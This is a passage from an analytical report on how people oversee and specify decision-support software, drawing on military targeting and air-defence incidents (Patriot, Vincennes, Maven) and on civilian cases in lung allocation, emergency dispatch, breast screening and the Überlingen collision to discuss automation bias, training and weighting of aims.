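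The shortened review may have removed the chance to do this, but more time with the same file would probably not have been enough. Excess trust could also have contributed, if people skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it. The reports don't describe what was on the screen, so there is no public evidence about whether the display was misleading. If it showed the date of the imagery, someone could have questioned it; otherwise, the display remedies discussed earlier would matter more than telling reviewers to be sceptical.

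A longer review of each person Lavender flagged could have caught some mistaken identities, if analysts had other intelligence on that person. It wouldn't have changed a threshold or a limit on civilian deaths that commanders had already approved. Only a review by people with authority over those settings could have changed them.

In Holbrook's experiments, participants had no other source to consult, so asking them to be more careful could have helped only a little. The cadets could check each aircraft against a guide, and they rarely followed wrong advice. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that the guide was the reason, but the result fits the finding that people add most when they have information the machine lacks.

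An army could find the main reason reviewers miss errors by planting some in an exercise. Some targets would have an old image with its date on the screen, others an old image with the date hidden, and others conflicting information that appears only in a separate system. If reviewers missed old images with visible dates even when they had ample time, the likely cause would be excess trust or inattention. If they caught those but missed the ones with hidden dates, the army would need to fix the display first.

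### Machine checks on machine output

Software can also help people review, and it may catch bad data better than extra reviewers would. A program can flag every image older than a set limit, search other databases for notes on the same coordinates, and look for schools and clinics on recent maps. It can run these checks on 5,000 targets without fatigue. The checks mostly don't require judgement, so it is natural to assign them to software. Dividing the work between people and machines was associated with better results in Vaccaro and colleagues' latest analysis.

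Suppose the headquarters with 5,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and 7,200 minutes of reviewers' time uses a checking program. The program flags 90 of the wrong targets and mistakenly flags 5% of the 4,900 good ones, which is 245. If reviewers take 15 minutes to check each of the 335 flagged targets, they use 5,025 minutes and have about 28 seconds left for each of the others.

If a 15-minute review catches nine in ten wrong targets and a 28-second review catches one in ten, reviewers catch 81 of the 90 wrong targets that the program flagged and one of the 10 it missed. The total is 82, compared with 20 when every target got 1.4 minutes. The reviewers work no more hours, but they spend most of their time where errors are likely.

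The gain depends on the checking program using different information from the software that proposed the target. If both use the same outdated database, the program will confirm the software's errors, and Holbrook's results suggest that this agreement will make people more confident. An enemy could also learn what triggers a flag. Reviewers should therefore give a random sample of unflagged targets a full review, which would also let the headquarters estimate how many errors the program misses.

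Another danger, in light of Minab, is that the link to the other databases could fail and the program flag nothing. Reviewers may then give every target 28 seconds and catch only 10 of the 100 errors, half as many as with no checking program. To prevent this, the display has to distinguish "checked, no conflict found" from "not checked", and the system should block approval of any unchecked target until a named person has done the check by hand.

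## What training does each direction need?

An officer who reviews target files flagged by a program needs different practice from the one who decides what the program should flag. The reviewer has to practice judging how far to trust a confidence figure, tracing claims to their sources, recognizing where the system tends to fail, and overruling it while there is still time. The officer who instructs the program has to practice stating aims and limits, choosing weights, testing the program on hard cases, and noticing when earlier instructions no longer fit.

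### An exercise for each skill

To practise specifying, the port's staff could spend an hour writing the air-defence settings. The commander then decides what to do about 40 test tracks without seeing the software's decisions, and an instructor compares the two. Suppose the decisions differ on 9 tracks, and on only 2 after the staff revises the settings. The improvement proves little, because the staff has tuned the settings to those 40 tracks. If the decisions differ on 8 of 40 new tracks, the staff has fixed individual cases without getting much closer to what she wants. Halfway through the second set of tracks, a ceasefire message arrives among the routine traffic. Nobody reminds the staff that the cost ratio was set during the raids, and the instructor times how long they take to change it.

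To practise reading the machine's recommendations, the lieutenant gets 60 of them, 12 of which are wrong. Four are overconfident because of rain, four rest on three reports that copy a single sighting, and four come from a frozen data feed. She has 20 seconds to accept, check or overrule each one. Her score has to count both the bad recommendations she accepts and the good ones she rejects. If she rejects 9 of the 12 bad recommendations but also 16 of the 48 good ones, she is right 41 times, while a lieutenant who accepted everything would be right 48 times. She has learned to be suspicious but still needs practice telling bad recommendations from good ones.

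### What the Navy did after the *Vincennes*

After the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, the US Navy worked for about a decade on how people read what machines report. Its research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), redesigned both the displays and the training for air-defence teams.

The researchers first studied how officers decide. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that in 87% of the relevant exchanges of information, captains and their tactical action officers sized up the situation by matching it to something familiar. In another 12%, they built a story to explain facts that didn't fit. In baseline tests, experienced officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment despite later information. These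 errors closely resemble the ones investigators and later analysts suspected aboard the *Vincennes*. Since experts made them in a simulator, picking better officers would probably not have been enough to prevent them.

The designers had the software interpret as little as possible. It displayed data the ship already had in a form that left the crew less to remember. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing, a plot replayed its past height and range, and a timeline showed which planned responses the crew had already made. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it. For example, the crew might have to assume that an aircraft was carrying a weapon to treat it as a threat, and they could send a friendly fighter to check.

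Eight expert teams then ran four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the new display beside their usual ones and two without it. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers using the new display 66% of the time. With it, the teams identified more of the critical contacts early, sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. All three differences were significant. None of these measures covers firing on harmless aircraft, the error that started the programme. The trial also couldn't separate the effects of the display's parts, such as the altitude arrow and the evidence panel.

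The training is described by Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. All the programme's methods together would have taken about 12.5 hours, so for a final trial they cut the course to 5.5:

- 2.5 hours at a computer, working through short combat scenes on decision-making
- a half-hour workshop on recognising good and bad teamwork
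- 2.5 hours of team scenarios, after which the members learned to run their own debriefing

In the debriefings, teams used the new display to replay a scenario and pause it at difficult moments. One such moment arose from the rules of engagement, which required crews to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before they warned it. In waters like the Persian Gulf, the aircraft could often release a weapon before leaving that airspace, and inexperienced students often mishandled the situation. The exercise was meant to improve their reactions, but it also showed that the rule didn't suit the geography. A crew that finds such a problem in a debriefing can ask for a better rule.

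The final trial would compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. This comparison can show that the combination works, but not whether the display or the training was responsible. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to refine the procedure. Four teams had completed the trial by June 1999.

Separate evidence supports training alone. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty reported in 1999 that naval teams trained to adapt their coordination under stress, partly by passing on information before anyone asked for it, performed better than they had before the training and better than untrained teams. This is good evidence that a short course can improve how people work with each other, but weaker evidence that a course can teach them to recognize when a machine is wrong.

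### Two aircraft over Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives an account from inside the Army. He had worked there on Patriot as a psychologist since the late 1970s, and he led the human factors study after the shootdowns.

Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, where an operator has to authorise each engagement, or in an automatic mode, where it fires unless someone stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where misidentification is much more likely. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter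 and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war. If each sortie passed a Patriot radar once and the software mistook one in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew that believed every report would then be wrong nearly a third of the time.

According to Hawley, the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system's output. The Army was very pleased with Patriot's use against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and afterward it assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. Crews mostly practiced rote drills, and those who performed the drills correctly counted as ready. Hawley had written an unpublished paper in 1992 on the dangers of this kind of automation. A warrant officer from the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

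The two shootdowns involved failures in different directions of communication. The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew trusted it, an error in interpreting the system's output. The battery's communications suite was still in transit, so the crew had little chance to check with anyone else.

The F-18 shootdown was closer to a failure of specification. After the first shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the automatic mode on. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the crews to prepare, but with the launchers ready and in automatic mode, the software could fire. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile, but it found the F-18. An Army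 board recommended a reprimand for the director, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Army then accepted that the system could be wrong. It added similar incidents to the training and taught operators how to query a classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient, and that the same kinds of error recurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He recommends hands-on practice with "tough cases" that stretch a crew's understanding of the system. He also doubts that training can make people reliable at watching a nearly autonomous system for hours, and considers this in many respects an unreasonable expectation.

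*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. It treats decisions by procurement officials and contractors as central to the 2003 shootdowns and the *Vincennes* incident, without denying that people made mistakes. The F-18 case partly supports this, because no course would have prevented the false track, and the mode in which "ready" could mean "fire" was a design decision. Still, a tactical director who had once given that order in a simulator, in that mode, would have seen that it launched a missile.

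### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot, including firing by itself under human supervision, but the Navy ran it differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems to show how an organisation can shape its operators' trust.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement, the default in guidance from 2002 | Decisions by people, with automatic functions available |
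| Identifying a track | Largely left to the system | Several qualified sailors take part, and can work manually even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills, with little practice in judgement | Warnings that equipment may malfunction, and study that never ends |
| What went wrong | Crews accepted false classifications | The *Vincennes* crew disregarded correct data |

Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the Patriot incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. The approval requirement didn't help crews that had learned to approve the system's engagements. Kahn and colleagues count three friendly-fire incidents to Hawley's two because they include one in which coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

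The comparison has too few accidents to show which service had the safer approach, and Kahn and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their evidence for the Navy's attitude includes a training manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so the manual may partly reflect what the Navy learned from it. The manual warns sailors that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty, but it also says they must assume a contact is an enemy if they get no correct response and time is short. A sailor could follow this advice, distrust his equipment completely and still shoot down an airliner. Anyone who trains sailors to be sceptical of the machine must also decide what they should do when nobody knows what the contact is.

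### Practising with a machine that fails

In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, James Ryseff (2024) of RAND, an American research organisation, argues that soldiers should learn about machines the way they learn about each other. He thinks repeated use under realistic conditions would teach them more about a machine's strengths and weaknesses than its explanations do, so he would put prototypes into exercises early. This is sensible as far as it goes, but he offers no trial of it, and the Army had plenty of experience with Patriot after 1991, most of which taught it that the system worked.

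Training seems to help more when it includes machine failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people manage a simulated life-support system with help from a program that diagnosed faults. They warned some participants that the program could be wrong and let others experience its failures in training. The second group later checked the program's advice more thoroughly, though still incompletely. The experiment was small.

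The type of failure people see in training matters too. Jürgen Sauer and colleagues (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar task. For one group the automation was always right, for another it sometimes gave the wrong diagnosis, and for a third it sometimes missed a fault. In a test a week later, everyone faced both types of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The training had also produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test.

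So crews that practise only with false alarms may not be ready for a missing warning, which reportedly misled people at Minab. This would also fit Hawley's observation that Patriot crews had trouble when a test departed from its script, even after the Army added the 2003 incidents to their training. Neither experiment used weapons crews, so the size of any benefit for them is unknown.

Instructors also have to decide how often the machine should fail. If the real system is wrong on 2% of tracks, a session of 50 tracks has a 36% chance of containing no errors. A trainee would need about 150 tracks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Raising the error rate to 20% solves this but may teach trainees to reject good advice. Instructors could tell them that the exercise contains ten times the usual number of errors, then follow it with a longer session at the real rate. The longer session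 would test whether trainees can stay alert when almost nothing goes wrong, a skill Hawley doubts anyone can teach.

### What people lose when software does the work

A crew also needs to manage without the machine when an enemy jams its link or corrupts its data. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to point out such growths.

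Doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Whether the AI caused the drop is less certain. The study was observational, the patients in the two periods were different people, and other things in the clinics may have changed. In the later period, examinations done with AI found growths in only about 25% of patients, below the earlier rate without it, which suggests that the doctors' dependence on AI wasn't the whole explanation. The study also covers only three months of exposure, so it can't show whether the loss would grow or how quickly practice would reverse it.

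People who are still learning may have more to lose. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later examination taken without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Planning an operation is very different from school mathematics, but an army could also choose software that gives hints instead of answers.

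Emelia Probasco wrote about the military version of the problem in *Foreign Affairs*. According to CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), her essay examines how growing use of AI could affect military decisions and human judgement as the Pentagon brings the technology into training as well as operations. Relying on AI could weaken judgement by taking away practice. A captain who drafts 50 plans and hears a colonel criticise them learns what a bad plan looks like. If software drafts the plans, she may reach the colonel's job, where others rely on her to review plans, without having learned how to criticise them.

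Commanders are worrying about this too. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports new research suggesting that people can lose abilities they hand over to AI. It also quotes Pierre Vandier, a French admiral with a senior NATO command, who says that people who use AI more will use their brains "in a different way". The change he describes isn't necessarily for the worse.

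One reply to the argument is that an army can accept losing a skill if the machine is better at it and always available. Suppose software raises a staff's accuracy by 10 percentage points when it works but, because the staff is out of practice, lowers it by 6 points when it fails. If it works 95% of the time, the staff gains 9.2 points on average. But an enemy will try to choose when the software fails, so the average understates the harm. A second reply is that education may protect judgement. West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did, which might support this, but they were taking a short test and had not spent ten years using good software. Ryseff would add that soldiers who avoid immature AI will have to learn to use it under fire.

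These replies support training both with and without the machine. A headquarters could run one planning exercise in four unaided and compare the results over time. It has to collect the first results before the software arrives, or it won't be able to tell later whether unaided planning has got worse.

### American training in 2026

Some Army units have learned to use the Maven targeting system mainly through exercises. The 18th Airborne Corps developed its methods in a series called Scarlet Dragon, where soldiers worked closely with the software's developers. The corps's much-quoted staff savings measure output and don't show how many of the software's errors its small targeting cell could find.

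US Army Pacific takes a much lighter approach. Tuva Siegel reports in Warrior Maven that every update for its commander, General Ronald Clark, begins with a "data minute" in which the staff looks at a use of generative AI or software agents. This regularly reminds senior officers of the subject and takes almost no time. Siegel reports no measured effect on their decisions, and a minute spent showing what a tool can do leaves little time to explore how it fails.

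CSET has proposed training closer to how armies already handle dangerous equipment. Operators of decision-support systems would train on the systems' limits, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination for their role. Units would need regular certification. Each would also have a responsible-AI officer, modelled on existing safety officers, who would spread knowledge of the systems, record software flaws and user mistakes, and report incidents upwards. The incident records may be the most valuable part, because they would give instructors real failures to teach from. The proposals have no trial results, and Hawley's experience with Patriot crews is a reason for caution, because those crews' certificates showed only that they could perform the drills.

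The Pentagon would struggle to run such a scheme now. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines the department's responsible-AI work. It explains that the Office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer sets guidance and provides services such as training, while the armed services and agencies do most of the work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible had filled three of its ten posts in February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan remained incomplete in April. A council for sharing problems and solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

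The Pentagon's chief technology officer says that the department gained about 1.42 million AI users in a year, an increase of 1,775%. That implies it started with about 80,000, so the great majority of users are new.

GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools for recognising targets and for tactical decisions. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the department's principles, which are set out in a memo and so carry less weight than a formal instruction. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements didn't align with the principles, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Without monitoring, instructors wouldn't learn of current failures they could teach.

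The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but KJZZ reports that it hadn't acted on them by 22 October. An earlier recommendation to put someone in charge of identifying the department's AI workforce, with a timeline, also remains open, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Courses are hard to plan until the department settles who needs them. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that the staff shortage could make it harder to spread AI literacy, and that soldiers need to recognise when it is inappropriate to hand a decision to a machine.

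### Does anyone teach specification?

The controlled results in this field come from the Navy's work on displays and teamwork and from laboratory studies of failing automation. They all concern how people read information or work together. The data minutes, the changes to Patriot courses and CSET's qualifications have no published effect sizes, and they also mostly concern reading information.

Officers learn to write commander's intent for human subordinates, and Shattuck's study of company commanders suggests that even this needs improvement. Among the proposals above, only CSET's clearly covers telling machines what people want. It advises commanders to prepare their forces to adjust software settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. Individual units may already teach this, or teach people to write instructions for language models, without publishing anything about it.

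People don't seem to learn this skill without help. In 2023, J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people with little AI experience try to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. They tended to experiment haphazardly, draw broad conclusions from a single success or failure, and expect the software to take instructions as a person would. The study was small and its task was about cooking, but a military staff that tests its settings on only one convenient track would also be generalizing from a single case.

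An army could test whether training helps by running the port exercise with two groups of staffs. One group would first spend a day writing limits, testing them on awkward cases and looking for outdated settings, while the other would spend the day on ordinary planning. The army would then need to compare only how many new tracks the software and the commander answer differently, and how many minutes pass before somebody notices the ceasefire.

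## What medicine, aviation and emergency services show

As the port's staff would in that exercise, American transplant doctors decided how much each of several aims should count and gave the weights to software. They did this in public, and recorded who got a transplant and who died waiting. Hospitals, ambulance services and airlines usually keep better records of outcomes than armies do in war, so their cases are useful tests of specification and rendering.

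### How donated lungs got their weights

When someone donates lungs after death, software ranks the waiting patients, and their hospitals receive offers in that order. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for the United States, which until 2023 first sorted patients into classes, largely by distance from the donor. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explains that a very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank behind a healthier one at 249.

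The network wanted to replace the classes with a single score, an approach it calls continuous distribution. It first needed to know how much weight its existing rules gave each factor. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) worked backwards from past rankings to find weights that would roughly reproduce them. For lungs from adult donors, proximity accounted for 81% of the score and medical priority for only 10%.

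To find out what people wanted instead, the network used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare aims two at a time. In a simplified example, someone might call urgency twice as important as survival after the transplant, and survival twice as important as short travel. The weights are then in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. If the person's answers aren't fully consistent, the method finds the weights that fit them best.

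In 2020, 196 patients, professionals and members of the public took part. They favoured children, survival before and after the transplant, and patients whose biology makes them hard to match. Efficiency generally ranked low, except among people who worked for the organisations that recover organs. The result therefore depended partly on who answered, and the volunteers were not a representative sample of any of these groups.

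The lung committee treated these answers as a starting point. It had analysts simulate ten sets of weights, and researchers at MIT calculated how much improving results on one aim would worsen them on another. They found, for instance, that raising the weight for children beyond 30% brought children no further benefit. The middle column below shows the weights that took effect in March 2023, and the last column shows an amendment from 2026.

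| What earns points | Maximum from 2023 | Maximum from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (risk of dying within a year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after the transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, immune sensitivity and height | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 at registration | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Efficient placement, mainly short distance | 10 | 15 |

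Because the network publishes its formulas, anyone can calculate how much one factor counts relative to another. Under the 2023 weights, an extra year of expected life after the transplant added 5 points. Being a child added 20 points, the same as four extra years of expected life.

A patient expected to live 30 days of the coming year without a transplant got about 19 points for urgency, and one expected to live 180 days got about 4. The points followed a curve because the committee reasoned that losing a day matters more to someone with four days left than to someone with a hundred.

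The modelling still left much to the committee's judgement. In the simulation, 435 people died on the waiting list under the old rules, 260 when urgency and later survival had equal weight, and 231 when urgency had twice the weight of survival. The committee chose equal weights, which matched the preferences people had expressed, although the simulation showed 29 more deaths on the waiting list than with double weight on urgency.

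### What happened to the patients

According to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*, the transplant rate rose in the first year from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting. Removals from the list because of death or severe illness fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. The median distance between donor and recipient hospitals doubled from 192 to 385 nautical miles.

These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed too, including the supply of donors. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell to 13.4 per 100 patient-years after the change but rose to 16.2 in 2024. They suggest the rise may be temporary, because the sickest patients leave the list quickly under the new rules.

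The simulation also had a serious flaw, because it didn't screen out incompatible blood types. Patients with blood type O, who make up about half the waiting list, can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs suit everyone. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* shows that in the first months total transplants rose by 15.9% while transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276. The network discovered the flaw in July 2023. It changed the blood-type points in September, and the type O transplant rate rose from 218 to 263 per 100 patient-years.

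The harm to type O patients was unintended and arose because the committee had chosen its weights using a faulty prediction of their effects. Most results were improving, so an overall average would have hidden the harm, but the network found it by counting each blood type separately.

### A small change in weight and a large change in scale

The second correction was more controversial. Organ recovery organisations had increasingly been offering lungs outside the ranked order, and federal officials linked the rise to the new system's longer distances and more complicated logistics. On 20 November 2025 the network's board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight of efficient placement from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights in proportion.

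The OPTN (2025) meeting summary records that the lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system at that time. The practice was already declining, and the committee had little time for modelling. It recommended the 15% option only if the board insisted on acting. In its limited modelling, weights above 15% were associated with more deaths on the waiting list.

The board raised the weight from 10% to 15%, but it also replaced the scale that turns distance into points, and the change of scale mattered more, as it did with the plans for reaching the besieged town. By the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to score 1.25 points less than one at 400, and now scores 9 points less. The extra 600 miles used to count as much as three months of expected life after the transplant, and now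 count as much as almost two years.

In a modelling study reported by RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, 23.9% of the candidates who ranked in the top ten for an organ under the earlier weights fell out of the top ten under the new ones. Type O patients lost the most priority, two years after the network had corrected the rules to help them.

The amendment took effect in May 2026 and expires after 12 months unless the board adopts or replaces it. Patients and transplant doctors objected in the public consultation that followed, and some wanted the network to enforce the existing order instead of rewarding proximity. This is a reasonable objection, because people can stop following a ranking even when its weights are right. But a ranking that people find too hard to carry out won't achieve what its designers intended, even if the weights are right.

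### Instructions for a patient who can't speak

Unlike lung weights, which apply to thousands of people, an advance directive records one person's wishes about medical treatment in case they later can't express them. Devitt used such directives as the model for commanding machines by stated intent, so it matters how well they guide the people who have to apply them.

Peter Ditto and colleagues tested this in 2001 with 401 people aged 65 or over and the relatives or friends they had chosen to decide for them. The patients stated which life-sustaining treatments they would want in nine illness scenarios, and the deciders tried to predict their answers. Some deciders first read a directive the patient had completed, and some also discussed it with the patient. Neither group predicted the patients' answers significantly more accurately than deciders who had no directive, though discussion made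 some pairs feel they understood each other better.

Across 16 studies that David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed in 2006, people chosen to decide for patients predicted the patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. Even people who have known someone for decades make many mistakes about what that person would want. The 68% rate is much higher than the one-third match between company and battalion commanders in Shattuck's study, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

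Directives also often include too little detail about the situation that arises. Joan Teno and colleagues examined 688 directives from seriously ill patients in American hospitals in 1997. Only 36 gave specific instructions about life-sustaining treatment, and 22 of those called for forgoing it in the patient's current condition. Treatment matched the instructions in nine of those 22 cases.

Maria Silveira and colleagues reported more favourable results in 2010 from a study of older Americans who had died. Among those with directives, 83% of those who asked for limited care had received it, and 97% of those who asked only for comfort care had received that. Relatives supplied this information after the deaths, and people who write directives may differ from those who don't, so the directives may not be the only reason patients received the care they asked for.

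A randomised trial in Melbourne by Karen Detering and colleagues (2010) gives stronger evidence for a fuller process, in which trained staff helped older hospital patients think through their wishes, discuss them with their families and record them. Among patients who died within six months, doctors and family knew and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who had received this help, compared with 8 of the 27 who had received ordinary care.

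Ditto's and Detering's results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Detering's team checked whether people knew and respected patients' end-of-life wishes, while Ditto's asked people deciding for a patient to extend that patient's wishes to many hypothetical cases. A written preference seems to work best when it names the decision that comes up and the people who must carry it out have heard it explained. It is a much weaker guide to other decisions, the ones for which a machine acting under commander's intent would need it most.

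### An alert that changed little

Copenhagen's emergency service tested a simple form of rendering, an alert on a screen. When someone's heart stops, the person who answers the emergency call has to recognise it, send help and talk the caller through chest compressions. A machine-learning model analysed calls and estimated, second by second, whether the patient was in cardiac arrest.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) compared the model with the dispatchers over about 169,000 calls, including 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests.

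| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly left alone | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The model detected more cardiac arrests and detected them faster, but more than four in five of its alerts were false, mostly because cardiac arrests are rare.

In the trial, when the model suspected a cardiac arrest during a call, the researchers randomly either showed the alert to the dispatcher or hid it. Among confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the alert typically appeared some 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest.

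The trial had little room to show a benefit. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all cardiac arrests but 90.5% of those the model flagged, probably because the same calls were easy for both. Even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition of the flagged arrests could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, and the researchers had sized the trial around a difference of 10. The result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 7 points, so it doesn't prove that such alerts are useless.

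A better detector doesn't automatically make its users better at recognising cardiac arrest. In 22 calls, the model correctly warned of an arrest and the dispatcher still didn't recognise it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool didn't explain its predictions. A dispatcher who had seen mostly false alerts, and had a frightened caller on the line, couldn't tell which words had set off this one.

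The service could have removed the choice from dispatchers by sending a full response to every alert. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that this would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests across the two groups and sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency runs, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest caught. The service could decide in advance whether that is worthwhile, instead of leaving the decision to each dispatcher.

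### Advice that helped radiologists

A Swedish trial of breast screening, led by Kristina Lång, had a better result. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists to examine.

According to results from 2025, radiologists using the software found cancer in 338 of about 53,000 women (6.4 per 1,000), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in a group of almost the same size that had two readers and no AI. False alarms barely rose, from 1.4% to 1.5%, and the number of readings fell by 44%.

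Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which suggest that screening missed something. Results from 2026 showed 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the software saved work by missing many more dangerous tumours.

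Several differences from Copenhagen could explain the success. A radiologist can examine a marked spot and judge it while the image stays in front of her and no caller is waiting. The software also determined how many people looked at each image, so it could help even if its marks didn't change anyone's judgement. This resembles the earlier proposal to have reviewers spend most of their time on targets flagged by a checking program. The Swedish trial also randomised all the women, so it could detect gains anywhere in the screening process.

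The trial didn't separate the effects of the marks and the scores. It also didn't test whether the radiologists would read less accurately if the software failed, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have done worse without theirs. Still, the trial is an exception to the usual finding that a person and an AI together seldom do better than the stronger of the two alone, or at least a sign that dividing the work well matters more than adding advice.

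### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

A person sometimes gets clear but conflicting advice from a machine and another person. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working alone at two stations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning on his radar system. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

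Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft through their transponders. When two aircraft with TCAS are about to collide, their units coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who couldn't see the TCAS instructions, repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

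Each crew had reason to trust the source it followed, but the danger arose because they followed different ones. The two aircraft would probably have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and probably also if both had obeyed only the controller. German investigators found that the international rules and the operators' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether TCAS or the controller should take priority. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as more important and TCAS as an additional aid.

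Two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, did not make explicit until November 2003 that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller's. A controller who learns of a TCAS instruction must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

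The investigators also asked for better training to give pilots confidence in the system, and the international guidelines call for practising the manoeuvres as well as learning the theory. Engineers later improved TCAS to reverse its instructions more reliably when one aircraft was moving the wrong way. The rule, the training and the redesign support each other, since a pilot has only a few seconds to go against a controller's instruction.

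### Taking the lessons to war

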